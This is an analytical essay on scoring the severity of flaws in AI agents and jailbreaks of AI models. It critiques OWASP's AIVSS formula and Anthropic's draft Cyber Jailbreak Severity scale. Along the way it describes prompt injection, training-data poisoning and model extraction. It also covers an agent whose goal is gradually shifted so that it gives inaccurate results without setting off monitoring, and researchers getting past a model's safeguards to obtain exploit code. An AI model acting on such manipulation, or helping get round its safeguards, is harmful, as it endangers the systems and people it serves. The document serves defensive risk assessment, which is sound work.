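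This objection is correct, but SSVC is easier to dispute than CVSS. A hospital administrator who disagrees with a row can see what it requires and argue for a different outcome, whereas hardly anyone can say what is wrong with a CVSS constant such as 0.62. Changing a row also affects only that combination of inputs, while changing a CVSS constant can move thousands of scores. But if every organisation edits its tree, Attend may mean different things at different organisations, which makes outcomes harder to compare.

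Analysts can still disagree about the answers. In 2019, Spring and colleagues tried the first version on nine vulnerabilities, all using the same evidence. They agreed fairly well on whether attackers were exploiting a flaw and poorly on how much it threatened safety. The test was small and they had designed the system, so it says little about how consistent other analysts would be, but it suggests that consequences are hard to judge even without a formula. Some disagreements don't change the outcome, since half of the rows in CISA's tree lead to Track. But for an automatable flaw that gives attackers total control and is already being exploited, changing mission and well-being from Medium to Low lowers the outcome from Act to Attend.

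CERT/CC's *EPSS → SSVC Intro* introduces several ways of using EPSS scores in SSVC decisions. An SSVC decision tree works with a limited set of answers, so someone has to decide, for example, which probabilities count as high, and check those cut-offs again when a new version of EPSS comes out.

### What each would need for AI

A version of EPSS for AI would need a large, dated record of confirmed events and of cases in which nothing happened. For software, the CVE list identifies the flaws and sensors record attempts to exploit some of them, so the model can learn how the exploited flaws differ from the rest. A list of AI incidents contains only the events. If it contained 500 cases of chatbots giving dangerous medical advice, estimating the probability of such a case would still require knowing how often chatbots gave medical advice without causing harm.

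For jailbreaks, an AI company could collect some of this information by logging successful and failed attempts on its own models. It would have to record which version of the model and its safeguards each attempt targeted, because a technique that failed before an update might work after it. Other people could not check the resulting probabilities without access to similar logs. The company would have to estimate the harm separately, as EPSS users do.

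SSVC needs less data, but it needs a named decision-maker with actions to choose between. If an AI agent can leak patient records, its developer might retrain the model or suspend a feature, while a hospital that uses the agent might cut off its access to the records. The developer and the hospital would need separate decision trees, as a software maker and its customers do. An outcome of "Act" is of little use to a hospital that can neither change the agent nor manage without it. OWASP plans to pair its score for AI agents with SSVC, so someone will have to specify who acts on the result and what they can do.

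## OWASP's vulnerability score for AI agents

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to plan a task and then acts through other software, for example by reading a mailbox, querying a database or running code. An attacker who tampers with an agent's instructions can get files deleted or money sent, rather than just a bad reply as with a chatbot. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security. Its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts with a flaw's CVSS score and adds to it based on what the agent can do.

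### The case for a new score

CVSS describes damage as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. If a jailbreak gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison, the company's data stays secret and unaltered and its service keeps running, so it is hard to say which impact metric applies. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, argue that attacks on language models often target the model's decisions instead of causing technical damage. They tested whether existing scoring systems could tell such attacks apart.

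The researchers collected 56 attacks from the research literature, eight for each of seven types. The types included jailbreaks, prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model reads), poisoning of training data, and extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by studying its answers. They scored every attack under CVSS, SSVC, DREAD and Risk Rating, an older OWASP method. Three AI systems, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity, answered each scoring question separately. The researchers averaged the three answers, rounded the result to the nearest whole number, and checked the systems' reasoning.

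The scores varied little between attacks. Broadly worded factors distinguished the attacks better than factors with fixed, context-specific answers, such as the CVSS metrics. Mansour Bahar and Wazan concluded that language models need their own scoring systems.

Some of the similarity between scores may come from the method. The researchers averaged three models' ratings, so an attack rated 2, 5 and 8 for damage would get the same average as one rated 5, 5 and 5. Rounding removes more differences, since 5.6 and 6.4 both become 6. The researchers also had no independent measure of how much the attacks differ in severity. Sixteen of the 56 attacks were jailbreaks, and if those were similarly severe, their scores should be similar.

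They checked the models against nine CVEs that people had already scored. The models reproduced the published CVSS string exactly for seven of the nine, but the published SSVC answers for only one. By comparison, the Commerce Department's specialists produced identical CVSS strings for only 12 per cent of the flaws they scored. The models may have matched so many CVSS strings because the published strings had been online for years and were in their training data. Mansour Bahar and Wazan attribute the mismatches mainly to changes since the original assessments, such as attackers losing interest in a flaw. That would explain two of the eight SSVC mismatches.

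The experiment is therefore weak evidence that CVSS can't distinguish between attacks on AI. The argument about impact metrics is stronger and does not depend on the experiment.

### How AIVSS 0.8 works

OWASP published version 0.5 as a draft on 30 July 2025, according to TrustThink's *AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)* (2025). In November, AppSec Adventures' *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025) reported that version 1.0 would follow in 2026. Ken Huang, one of the project's leaders, announced version 0.8 on 19 March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. In mid-2026, the security company Spektion still listed 0.8 as the current version.

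AIVSS is based on the idea that an agent's abilities act as a "force multiplier" for ordinary flaws. OWASP gives the example of an SQL injection flaw with a CVSS score of 8.0. It considers the flaw dangerous in a passive reporting tool but catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret what it finds and email the results to a competitor.

For each flaw, an assessor first works out a CVSS version 4.0 score, then rates ten factors as 0, 0.5 or 1:

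| Factor | Rated 0 | Rated 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone in production or critical systems |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Broad, powerful tools, such as control of cloud systems |
| Language | Accepts only structured input | Plain-language prompts directly drive its actions |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Broad signals from its surroundings drive its decisions |
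| Non-determinism | Same input, same action | Highly variable, with weak guards |
| Opacity | Every decision is traceable | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory lasts across sessions |
| Identity | One fixed account | Can take on other roles while running |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Complex coordination with other agents |
| Self-modification | Fixed configuration | Can alter its tools or control flow, or write and run code |

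A rating of 0.5 covers the cases in between, such as memory that lasts for a single session. The assessor adds up the ten ratings to get the factor sum and applies two formulas:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The uplift adds part of the difference between the CVSS score and 10. A factor sum of 5, for example, adds about half of that difference.

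The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has published a working exploit or a detailed walkthrough, and 0.5 if no exploit is known. OWASP sets the default at 0.97, almost as high as the value for active attacks, because many attacks on agents are written in ordinary language that anyone can reuse, and because AI can quickly turn a description of a flaw into an attack.

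The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or missing defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong, validated ones. The default is 1. The final score is rounded to the nearest tenth and uses the same severity bands as CVSS.

In one of OWASP's ten worked examples, an attacker talks to a long-running online assistant and gradually shifts its goal, so that it gives inaccurate results without setting off any monitoring. The CVSS score is 2.1 (Low). Six factors get a 1: Language, Context, Non-determinism, Opacity, Persistence and Self-modification. Autonomy gets 0.5 and the other three get 0, which makes the factor sum 6.5. With the default multipliers,

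Uplift = (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98

AIVSS = (2.1 + 4.98) × 1 = 7.08

which rounds to 7.1 (High). More than two thirds of the score comes from the agent's abilities. When the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score, OWASP advises organisations to restrict the agent, for instance by shortening its memory or requiring more human oversight, instead of concentrating on patching the flaw.

### What changed after version 0.5

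In version 0.5, OWASP simply averaged the CVSS score and the factor sum and multiplied the result by the threat multiplier. It chose equal shares on the principle that the flaw and the agent's characteristics matter equally. The ten examples cover the same ten kinds of risk in both versions:

| Risk | CVSS | Factor sum, 0.5 | AIVSS 0.5 | Factor sum, 0.8 | AIVSS 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration of several agents | 8.3, later 9.4 | 6.5 | 7.2 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
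| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| Supply chain | 9.3 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 6.5 | 9.7 |
| Access control | 8.7 | 7.0 | 7.6 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 7.5 | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 5.5 | 6.3 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| Critical systems | 6.9 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 7.5 | 9.2 |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 7.5 | 8.9 |
| Untraceability | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
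| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 6.5 | 7.1 |

The new formula fixed a serious fault in version 0.5, which could score a severe attack too low. In the supply-chain example, an attacker plants code in a free software library and takes over every machine where an agent loads it. The agent's abilities hardly mattered to this attack, so the factor sum was only 1.0, which lowered the average and produced a score of 5.0 (Medium). With the same factor sum, the new formula would give 9.4.

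For goal manipulation, the new formula alone would raise the score from 3.0 to 5.2, and the higher factor ratings raise it further to 7.1. Every factor sum in the table rose between the two versions.

Seven of the ten factor sums in version 0.5 are also wrong. The ratings for tool misuse add up to 7.0, but the total is given as 8.5, and the other six incorrect totals are each half a point too high. OWASP wrote that it had adjusted these values to align with a risk ranking it had already specified, which may explain the discrepancies. All the sums in version 0.8 are correct.

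The code repository *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)* contains a different formula, which weights base metrics at 0.25, AI-specific metrics at 0.45 and impact metrics at 0.30.

### Equal weights

OWASP stipulated the weights in version 0.8. Each factor can close up to a tenth of the gap, so taking instructions in plain language counts as much as acting in a critical system without human approval. Equal weights are easy to understand and a reasonable starting point when nobody has data. In version 0.5, OWASP defended its simple average as a way to avoid complex and opaque weightings.

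But OWASP believes that some factors matter more than others. The version 0.8 document includes a matrix of the factors with the most influence on each risk. For untraceability, these factors are Opacity, Identity and Non-determinism. The formula does not use the matrix, and in the untraceability example the agent's autonomy and tools add as much to the score as its opacity.

Some of the factors also overlap with CVSS. The tool misuse example is rated High for impact on subsequent systems because the agent is connected to internal development tools. The same connections also give it the maximum score for the Tools and Multi-agent factors. This double counting adds little in the example, because its CVSS score of 9.4 is only 0.6 below the maximum of 10, but it could matter more for a flaw with a lower score.

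The weights have been compared with expert opinion once, and only roughly. In December 2025 the project asked its contributors to rank the ten risks by severity. They put access control first, closely followed by critical systems and goal manipulation, and put untraceability and cascading failures lowest. In the worked examples, goal manipulation has the lowest score and cascading failures the fifth highest. These results don't support the formula, but the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the contributors ranked whole categories and each example scores a single scenario. OWASP may have picked a mild case of goal manipulation.

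OWASP still cites the survey in support of a weighted score with many factors, because the contributors' average ratings of the ten risks spanned only 31 per cent of the possible range. But close averages can also come from disagreement. If half the contributors rank a risk first and half rank it last, its average falls in the middle.

### Scores that crowd at the top

CVSS rates three of OWASP's ten examples Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low. AIVSS 0.8 rates seven Critical and three High. Its uplift moves the range of scores from 2.1–9.4 to 7.1–10.0.

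The formula causes most of this crowding, because the uplift is largest for the mildest flaws. The table shows what happens to four CVSS scores in agents with different factor sums, using the default multipliers:

| CVSS score | Factor sum 2.5 | Factor sum 5 | Factor sum 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 4.9 | 7.3 |
| 4.0 | 5.5 | 6.9 | 8.4 |
| 7.0 | 7.7 | 8.5 | 9.2 |
| 9.0 | 9.2 | 9.5 | 9.7 |

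A factor sum of 7.5 is typical of OWASP's examples. In an agent with that sum, the mildest flaw scores 7.3, so no flaw is rated Low or Medium, and every flaw with a CVSS score of 6.2 or more is rated Critical. Flaws in such an agent can receive only 28 different scores, from 7.3 to 10.0.

A flaw with no impact also scores 7.3. CVSS gives such a flaw a 0, and the AIVSS report format accepts 0 as an input, but the formula has no exception for it. This seems inconsistent with the idea of a force multiplier, since zero harm multiplied by any number is still zero.

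OWASP's examples probably overstate the crowding in practice, because they are meant to illustrate serious risks in powerful agents. An office assistant that asks before every action, has a few tightly limited tools and never changes its own settings might have a factor sum of 4. A flaw in that assistant with a CVSS score of 5.0 would score 6.9 and stay in the Medium band.

Crowding would matter less if the uplift ranked the flaws better. OWASP warns that the uplift can "significantly reshuffle" the CVSS ranking, and tells organisations to rely on the new order. In its examples, only one pair changes places. Identity impersonation scores higher than cascading failures on CVSS (7.4 against 7.1) but slightly lower on AIVSS (9.3 against 9.4). The uplift also separates two flaws that tied at 9.4 on CVSS and, after rounding, creates a new tie at 9.7.

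The ranking of flaws can change more when agents differ a lot. A flaw with a CVSS score of 2.1 in an agent with the maximum score on all ten factors scores 9.8, which ranks it above a 9.0 flaw in software that scores zero on all of them. But if two flaws have the same factor sum and multipliers, the one with the higher CVSS score never ranks below the other. For a company with one agent, AIVSS may therefore keep the flaws in CVSS order and move all their scores closer to 10.

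### Whether assessors would agree

An AIVSS score needs 23 judgments: eleven for the CVSS base metrics, ten for the factors and two for the multipliers. Each factor has three possible answers, and version 0.8 describes all of them, which should help assessors agree. Disagreement about a factor also has little effect on the final score when the CVSS score is high. Changing one factor by half a point moves the score for tool misuse by about 0.03, compared with 0.38 for goal manipulation, which has a lower CVSS score.

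The changes between OWASP's two drafts give some idea of how stable the ratings are. Nine of the ten factors appear in both drafts, so 90 ratings across the ten examples can be compared. The project changed 40 of them, raising 37 and lowering three. Some of the changes may reflect more detailed descriptions or rewritten scenarios. But the supply-chain scenario stayed almost the same, and seven of its nine shared ratings still changed, four of them from 0 to 1.

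The examples also leave it unclear what assessors should rate. OWASP defines persistence as the agent's memory, but the agent in the untraceability example gets 0.5 for persistence because gaps in its logs last until someone fixes the defect. In the impersonation example, an attacker uses an agent to pose as somebody else and extort a chief executive, and the ratings describe the attacker's agent. In the supply-chain example, they mostly describe the victim's agent.

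Small differences in interpretation can change the severity band. In the goal manipulation example, OWASP rates Self-modification as 1 because the assistant updates its own goal. Under the published descriptions, an agent gets a 1 if it can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code, and 0.5 if it can change only its own prompts or settings. With a rating of 0.5, the factor sum falls to 6.0 and the score to 6.7, which is Medium.

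The same example has a more basic problem in its CVSS string, where OWASP sets User Interaction to Active because the attacker has to talk to the assistant. That metric covers whether anyone other than the attacker must act. Nobody else has to here, so the value should be None, and the CVSS score should be well above 2.1. The error supports part of the case for a new score, since even specialists find it hard to apply the CVSS questions to a conversation, but AIVSS still depends on the answers.

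### The mitigation factor

AIVSS makes one important improvement on CVSS by requiring the assessor to examine the agent. Under CVSS, facts about the local set-up are optional and most people leave them out. An AIVSS assessor has to find out whether a person approves the agent's actions, which tools it has and how long it remembers things. However, the formula accounts for what the agent is used for only if the assessor includes this in the CVSS score.

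The mitigation factor, the other local fact in the score, contradicts the rest of the design. OWASP describes the CVSS score as a "baseline risk floor" that the agent's abilities add to, but the mitigation factor multiplies the whole score, including the CVSS part. Strong mitigation limits the score to 6.7 (10 × 0.67), so even a flaw that CVSS rates at 10.0 and that attackers are already using becomes Medium. With partial mitigation the maximum is 8.3, so nothing can be Critical.

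Strong defences should lower a score, and can justify one below the CVSS base score, but the size of the reduction shouldn't be fixed. A defence that blocks an attack completely should reduce the score by much more than a third, while one that stops only some versions of the attack may deserve a smaller reduction. OWASP sets the lowest multiplier at 0.67 because, it argues, agents behave unpredictably and no defence can rule out every surprise. It calls the value provisional, says the designers chose it by consensus, and invites challenges.

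The mitigation level can also change the score substantially. For tool misuse, partial mitigation lowers the score from 9.9 to 8.2, and strong mitigation lowers it to 6.6. One judgment can therefore move a flaw down two severity bands, and the person making it may work for the company that wants a lower score. However, OWASP requires the assessor to show that the defences work before using a mitigation value below 1.

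Assessors may also find it hard to decide which part of the score should reflect a defence. Suppose a company requires a person to approve every action in the tool misuse example. The score stays at 9.9 after rounding if the assessor records this by lowering Autonomy from 1 to 0, but falls to 6.6 if the assessor counts it as strong mitigation.

### Arithmetic on an ordinal scale

OWASP says that AIVSS scores are ordinal and should not be averaged, because the result would be meaningless. CVSS scores are also ordinal, yet the AIVSS formula subtracts the CVSS score from 10, multiplies the difference and adds the result to the CVSS score.

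The only change in ranking between CVSS and AIVSS in OWASP's ten examples depends on the distance between two CVSS scores, which has no fixed meaning on an ordinal scale. Identity impersonation has a CVSS score of 7.4 and cascading failures 7.1, but cascading failures ranks higher under AIVSS, with a score of 9.4. If CVSS had given impersonation 8.0 instead, the CVSS order of all ten examples would be the same, but impersonation's AIVSS score would be 9.5 and the two would not change places.

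Using CVSS version 4.0 as the input makes the distances even less reliable, because its designers fitted each severity band separately.

OWASP could defend its formula as the NIST researchers defended the CVSS equation, by testing it against expert judgment. Experts would need to compare pairs of flaws in particular agents without seeing the scores, and OWASP would then check how often the formula agrees with them.

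### OWASP's answers to these problems

OWASP anticipates several of these objections. It tells organisations to use the severity bands and ignore differences within a band, so a 9.4 and a 9.7 have the same priority. This is sound advice for an ordinal score, but it leaves seven of the ten examples tied at Critical. OWASP also warns that its scores are not directly comparable with CVSS scores, but its bands have the same names and limits as those in CVSS. A company whose policy sets a deadline for fixing Critical flaws could easily apply the same deadline to both.

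The most useful safeguard is a record of how the score was calculated. OWASP's standard report format requires the CVSS vector string, all ten factor ratings and both multipliers, although the main text treats most of these as optional. With the full record, a reader can tell whether a 9.2 comes from a severe flaw in a limited agent or a moderate flaw in a powerful one, and can recalculate the score if the formula changes. The company can also use the record to work out what to change, which it couldn't do from the score alone.

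OWASP says it will calibrate the weights later. It plans to adjust the mitigation floor as organisations report how well their defences work, and has invited suggestions on weighting. Version 0.8 already takes account of more than 1,000 public comments on version 0.5. Comments can help make the descriptions clearer, but OWASP would need data on attacks to determine whether memory matters as much as autonomy.

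Some of those data may be easier to get for AI agents than they were for CVSS. Researchers can run the same attack hundreds of times on an agent with its memory on and then off, and count how often the attack succeeds. OWASP's list of references includes AgentDojo, a test environment for attacks on agents and defences against them. Researchers could use such tests to measure how much each factor changes an attacker's chance of success, although the tests would not settle how bad the consequences are.

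OWASP is also working on a companion method, based on SSVC, to help organisations turn severity bands into decisions. An online tool, *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization*, implements one version of it. For each agent, the user marks a list of risk factors as present, absent, unsure or not yet evaluated, and links them to known software flaws. The tool discards the absent factors and sorts the rest by status, then by the CVSS severity of the linked flaw. The stated reason for sorting is that CVSS scores are ranked labels, so arithmetic on them would be invalid.

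Sorting avoids the arithmetic but still requires choosing what matters most. Status comes first, so a Low severity flaw linked to a factor that is present ranks above a Critical flaw linked to a factor that nobody has evaluated. A company that has just installed an agent and evaluated few factors could fix minor flaws while a Critical one waits for an assessment. The tool also accepts scores from different CVSS versions side by side, which version 0.8 of AIVSS does not allow.

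## Severity levels for AI jailbreaks

AIVSS rates a flaw in a particular agent, but a jailbreak may work on several models, and its danger depends on what each model can do without its safeguards. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which rates jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks from CJS-0 to CJS-4. Anthropic drafted it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners after a dispute in which the company and the US government had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was.

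### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model for general use. Months earlier, the company had warned that Mythos could find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical software. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Anthropic routed certain Fable 5 requests, including those about cybersecurity and biology, to a different model, Opus 4.8. A small group of trusted partners got the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5.

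Three days later the US government placed export controls on both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, written code to demonstrate an exploit. The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals off the models. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

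Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models that Anthropic tested on the exploit produced the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had unblocked only routine defensive work. The company was assessing its own product, although it reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon. It also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but blocks harmless coding requests more often.

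The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic thought the episode had exposed the lack of a consistent way to evaluate and respond to jailbreaks. Anthropic cited CVSS as an example of what other fields had. Twenty days earlier, CISA had stopped requiring federal agencies to use CVSS to set their priorities.

### Four axes and five levels

To find a jailbreak's level, an assessor scores it on four axes:

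| Axis | What the assessor rates | Low scores | High scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Existing tools do as much (0) | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences if misused (4) |
| Breadth | How many distinct offensive tasks it works on | A single vulnerability (0) | Many targets or types of attack |
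| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret (0) | Already public |

Capability gain and ease of weaponization concern different skills. A jailbreak has a high capability gain if its output helps people who are already experts in cyberattacks. It is easy to weaponize if using it takes little skill with language models. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain because the attacker then needs expertise in cyberattacks to pick out the answers that work.

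If the capability gain is 0, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, which Anthropic calls None or Informational. Otherwise, the assessor adds the four scores, and the total sets an initial level, from Low (CJS-1) through Medium and High to Critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each of these levels to be several times more serious than the one before. If "several" means four, a CJS-4 jailbreak is 64 times as serious as a CJS-1.

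The assessor may then raise the level but not lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it: the jailbreak has produced something dangerous enough to need a response by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software; nobody can fix the weakness soon; or the jailbreak is worse when combined with others that remain open.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports published examples from both ends of the scale: a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, and a harmless, tutorial-style SQL injection exercise is CJS-0.

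### One flaw, two dates

Three of Anthropic's hypothetical examples use Log4Shell, a flaw in the widely used Log4j software. Apache released a fix on 10 December 2021, and Rapid7 lists the flaw with a CVSS version 3 score of 10. In each example, someone jailbreaks a model to find the flaw, and the model behaves the same way. Two are set in December 2021, when no other tool can find the flaw, so the jailbreak gets a high severity level. The third is set in the present, when every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

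CrowdSec's *How to Prioritise CVEs by Real Exploitation, Beyond CVSS* (2026) still lists Log4Shell's CVSS base score as 10, while the company's own measure of current attacks gives the flaw a 3. The temporal metrics in CVSS version 3.1 would barely lower the score, because reliable attack code exists and the official fix reduces it only to 9.5.

These ratings are all correct because they measure different things. CVSS rates the flaw itself, and a server that still runs the old version of Log4j is as easy to take over as it was in 2021. CrowdSec rates what attackers are doing. CJS rates what a model adds to attackers' abilities, and a model that finds Log4Shell today adds nothing to them.

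Stating the baseline is the best feature of CJS. Two sides in a dispute can then test their disagreement by running the same request on a scanner or a weaker model and comparing the results.

A moving baseline, however, can let danger build up gradually. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, calls this "risk creep" in *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). According to the paper, a fixed baseline gives developers a clear and consistent standard for assessing risk, but a cautious developer who uses one may fall behind competitors with weaker safeguards.

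CJS is open to this second problem. Suppose five models are released in succession, and jailbreaking each one takes attackers only slightly further than the model before it. Each jailbreak might score 1 for capability gain. Attackers with the fifth model would be five steps ahead of where they started, but no assessor would have recorded a gain above 1. A fixed baseline would show the whole change, but jailbreaks would keep scoring high for things that anyone can do. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that today's advanced capability may become ordinary defensive practice. A developer could avoid both problems by recording two gains, one over current tools and one over the tools available on a fixed date.

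The baseline also depends on other companies' safeguards. If a competitor releases an equally capable model that answers the same requests freely, jailbreaking the better-protected model no longer adds any capability. The level correctly reflects what the jailbreak adds, but it can fall because of another company's weak safeguards.

The most widely useful jailbreaks, those that work on many companies' models, could end up at CJS-0. This would happen if assessors compared each jailbroken model with its jailbroken competitors, because none would offer anything the others don't. The sensible rule would be to exclude from the comparison anything that attackers can get only through the same jailbreak, but Anthropic's text does not state such a rule.

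### Adding ranks to get exponential levels

The four scores are unweighted, so a point on any axis counts the same. A jailbreak could give experts a severe new capability but work on only one vulnerability, take great skill to use and be known only to the person who reported it. It could score 4 for capability gain and 0 on the other three axes. A mediocre jailbreak could score 1 on all four. Both total 4, so they start at the same level wherever the boundaries are set, though an assessor might raise the powerful one under the discretionary rule.

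The scores are also ranks, like the answers to CVSS metrics, so adding them needs some justification. One justification is that the harm from a jailbreak plausibly depends on how much it helps with each attack, multiplied by the number of attacks it helps with and the number of people who can use it. If one point on every axis meant "twice as much", adding points would have the same effect as multiplying those quantities. A jailbreak with three more points would be eight times as serious, and evenly spaced boundaries between levels would correspond to exponential increases in severity. The rule about zero capability gain, which has no counterpart in AIVSS, also fits this reading.

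Anthropic intends the severity levels to be exponential, but it defines the scores by description, and nothing ensures that the steps are equal. On the discoverability axis, one step separates a technique that takes specialist work to find from one that ordinary testing would reveal. That step might multiply the number of potential attackers by three or by a thousand. Researchers could measure the steps on some of the other axes. For example, they could time experts on the same task with and without the jailbroken model and check whether each point of capability gain saves a similar multiple of time. Until someone does, it is unknown whether the levels are exponential.

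If the levels are exponential, averaging them is even more misleading than averaging CVSS scores. Ten CJS-1 jailbreaks and one CJS-4 have an average level of about 1.3, which is close to CJS-1. But if each level is four times as serious as the one below, the single CJS-4 (Critical) jailbreak accounts for 86 per cent of the total seriousness.

### 0din's score from 0 to 10

0din, which offers bounties for jailbreaks, avoids adding ranks by using proportions. The formula in 0din's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* is

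Score = 10 × (0.25 × V + 0.15 × M + 0.30 × S + 0.30 × F)

V is the share of the tested companies whose models the technique affects, M the share of tested models, S the share of tested subjects, and F the average quality of the output, from 0 to 1. In 0din's example, a technique affects three of five companies, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, and the output averages 80 per cent:

Score = 10 × (0.15 + 0.105 + 0.2 + 0.24) = 6.95

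Differences between input values are meaningful, since six models are twice as many as three. The weights are still stipulated, and because the formula adds its terms, a high value in one can offset a zero in another. A technique that affects every company, model and subject but produces worthless output scores 7.0. One that produces perfect output from one company's model, on one subject, scores about 3.5, assuming 0din tests its maximum of five companies and 31 models. 0din's quality thresholds for bounty submissions should exclude the first technique, despite its higher score.

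The formula also has no baseline, so a detailed and correct answer scores high on output quality even if the same information is in any library. It weights all subjects equally, even though one of the five standard tests is whether a model reproduces the opening of a Harry Potter book. CJS does better on both points because it begins with what an attacker gains. However, 0din counts how many companies' models a technique works on, and therefore how many developers have to fix it, and CJS has no axis for this.

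### Severity and likelihood in one level

Capability gain and breadth describe what a jailbreak gives an attacker, while ease of weaponization and discoverability describe how soon someone is likely to use it. CJS therefore mixes consequence with likelihood more openly than CVSS does. Anthropic says a major consideration is the "real-world risk" a jailbreak creates. In CVSS terms, a CJS level falls between severity and risk.

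This makes the level more useful for deciding how quickly to respond, but it hides information needed to decide how to respond. A powerful technique that one trusted researcher has kept secret can have the same level as a weaker one that is widely shared on social media. In the first case, the developer can take some time to build a proper fix. In the second, people may already be using the technique, so the developer needs to look for misuse at once. Publishing the four scores with every level would show the difference, as the vector string does for CVSS. The date of the scores also matters, because capability gain falls when public tools improve, and discoverability can go from 0 to the maximum overnight if the researcher posts the technique.

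None of the axes records whether attackers are already using a jailbreak, even though Anthropic's example of the most severe class is one that someone is using to do devastating damage to power grids or banks. Anthropic also promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms such a case. An assessor could account for active use only by using their discretion to raise the level. CISA, after years of experience with software flaws, made active use one of the four facts that set a deadline.

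Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* criticises CJS for another omission, the lack of an axis for what the model can access. The same technique is a much smaller problem in a customer-service chatbot than in an agent that can change a company's live systems on its own. The article predicts that organisations will have to add this context themselves and that most won't, as happened with CVSS.

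The criticism applies mainly to agents. When an attacker turns a company's own agent against it, the systems connected to the agent matter a great deal, so the company would need something like AIVSS as well. Connected systems hardly matter when a person jailbreaks a chatbot to get help with attacking somebody else, because the victim is elsewhere.

### Levels that can only go up

The ban on lowering a level stops a developer from calculating an inconvenient result and then arguing for a lower one. It also means that every correction raises the level, so levels will drift upwards.

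As an invented example, suppose the sums put 100 jailbreaks at 50 Low, 30 Medium, 15 High and 5 Critical, and assessors then raise one in five of those below Critical by a single level. The result is 40 Low, 34 Medium, 18 High and 8 Critical. The number of Critical cases has grown by more than half, although the jailbreaks haven't changed. With only five levels, a modest upward drift in ratings could leave a developer with more Critical cases than its emergency team can handle.

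Broad jailbreaks may also be common. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests, in two of four leading models. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a US think tank, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found one for GPT-5.5 in six hours. Universal jailbreaks would score high for breadth and, once published, would get full marks for discoverability. Whether they reached CJS-4 would depend largely on the capability gain.

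Capability gain also gives an assessor the most room to lower a level, because a score of 0 ends the scoring at CJS-0. A public technique that works at the first attempt on dozens of tasks gets that level if the assessor decides that existing tools do as much. If the assessor gives it a 1 instead, its high scores on the other three axes count toward its level. Assessors also have discretion to raise levels, so jailbreaks could cluster at both ends of the scale.

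### Developers grading their own models

The people who judge capability gain will often work for the company that built the model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have a reason to understate severity, because they like to advertise that their models withstand outside testing. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers before release, and describes developers who listen to its findings but dispute their severity. Both writers want outside experts to have a larger role, which might benefit FAR.AI, but NIST made the same argument about software makers' incentives.

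They support CJS and want other companies to join. A public rubric already improves on Anthropic's bounty programme for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which grades submissions against criteria that researchers can't see. They also ask for an appeal to an independent expert. If a company overrode the expert, its leaders would have to sign off on the decision and include it in published statistics. In the longer term, they want an outside organisation to receive and grade reports for all developers.

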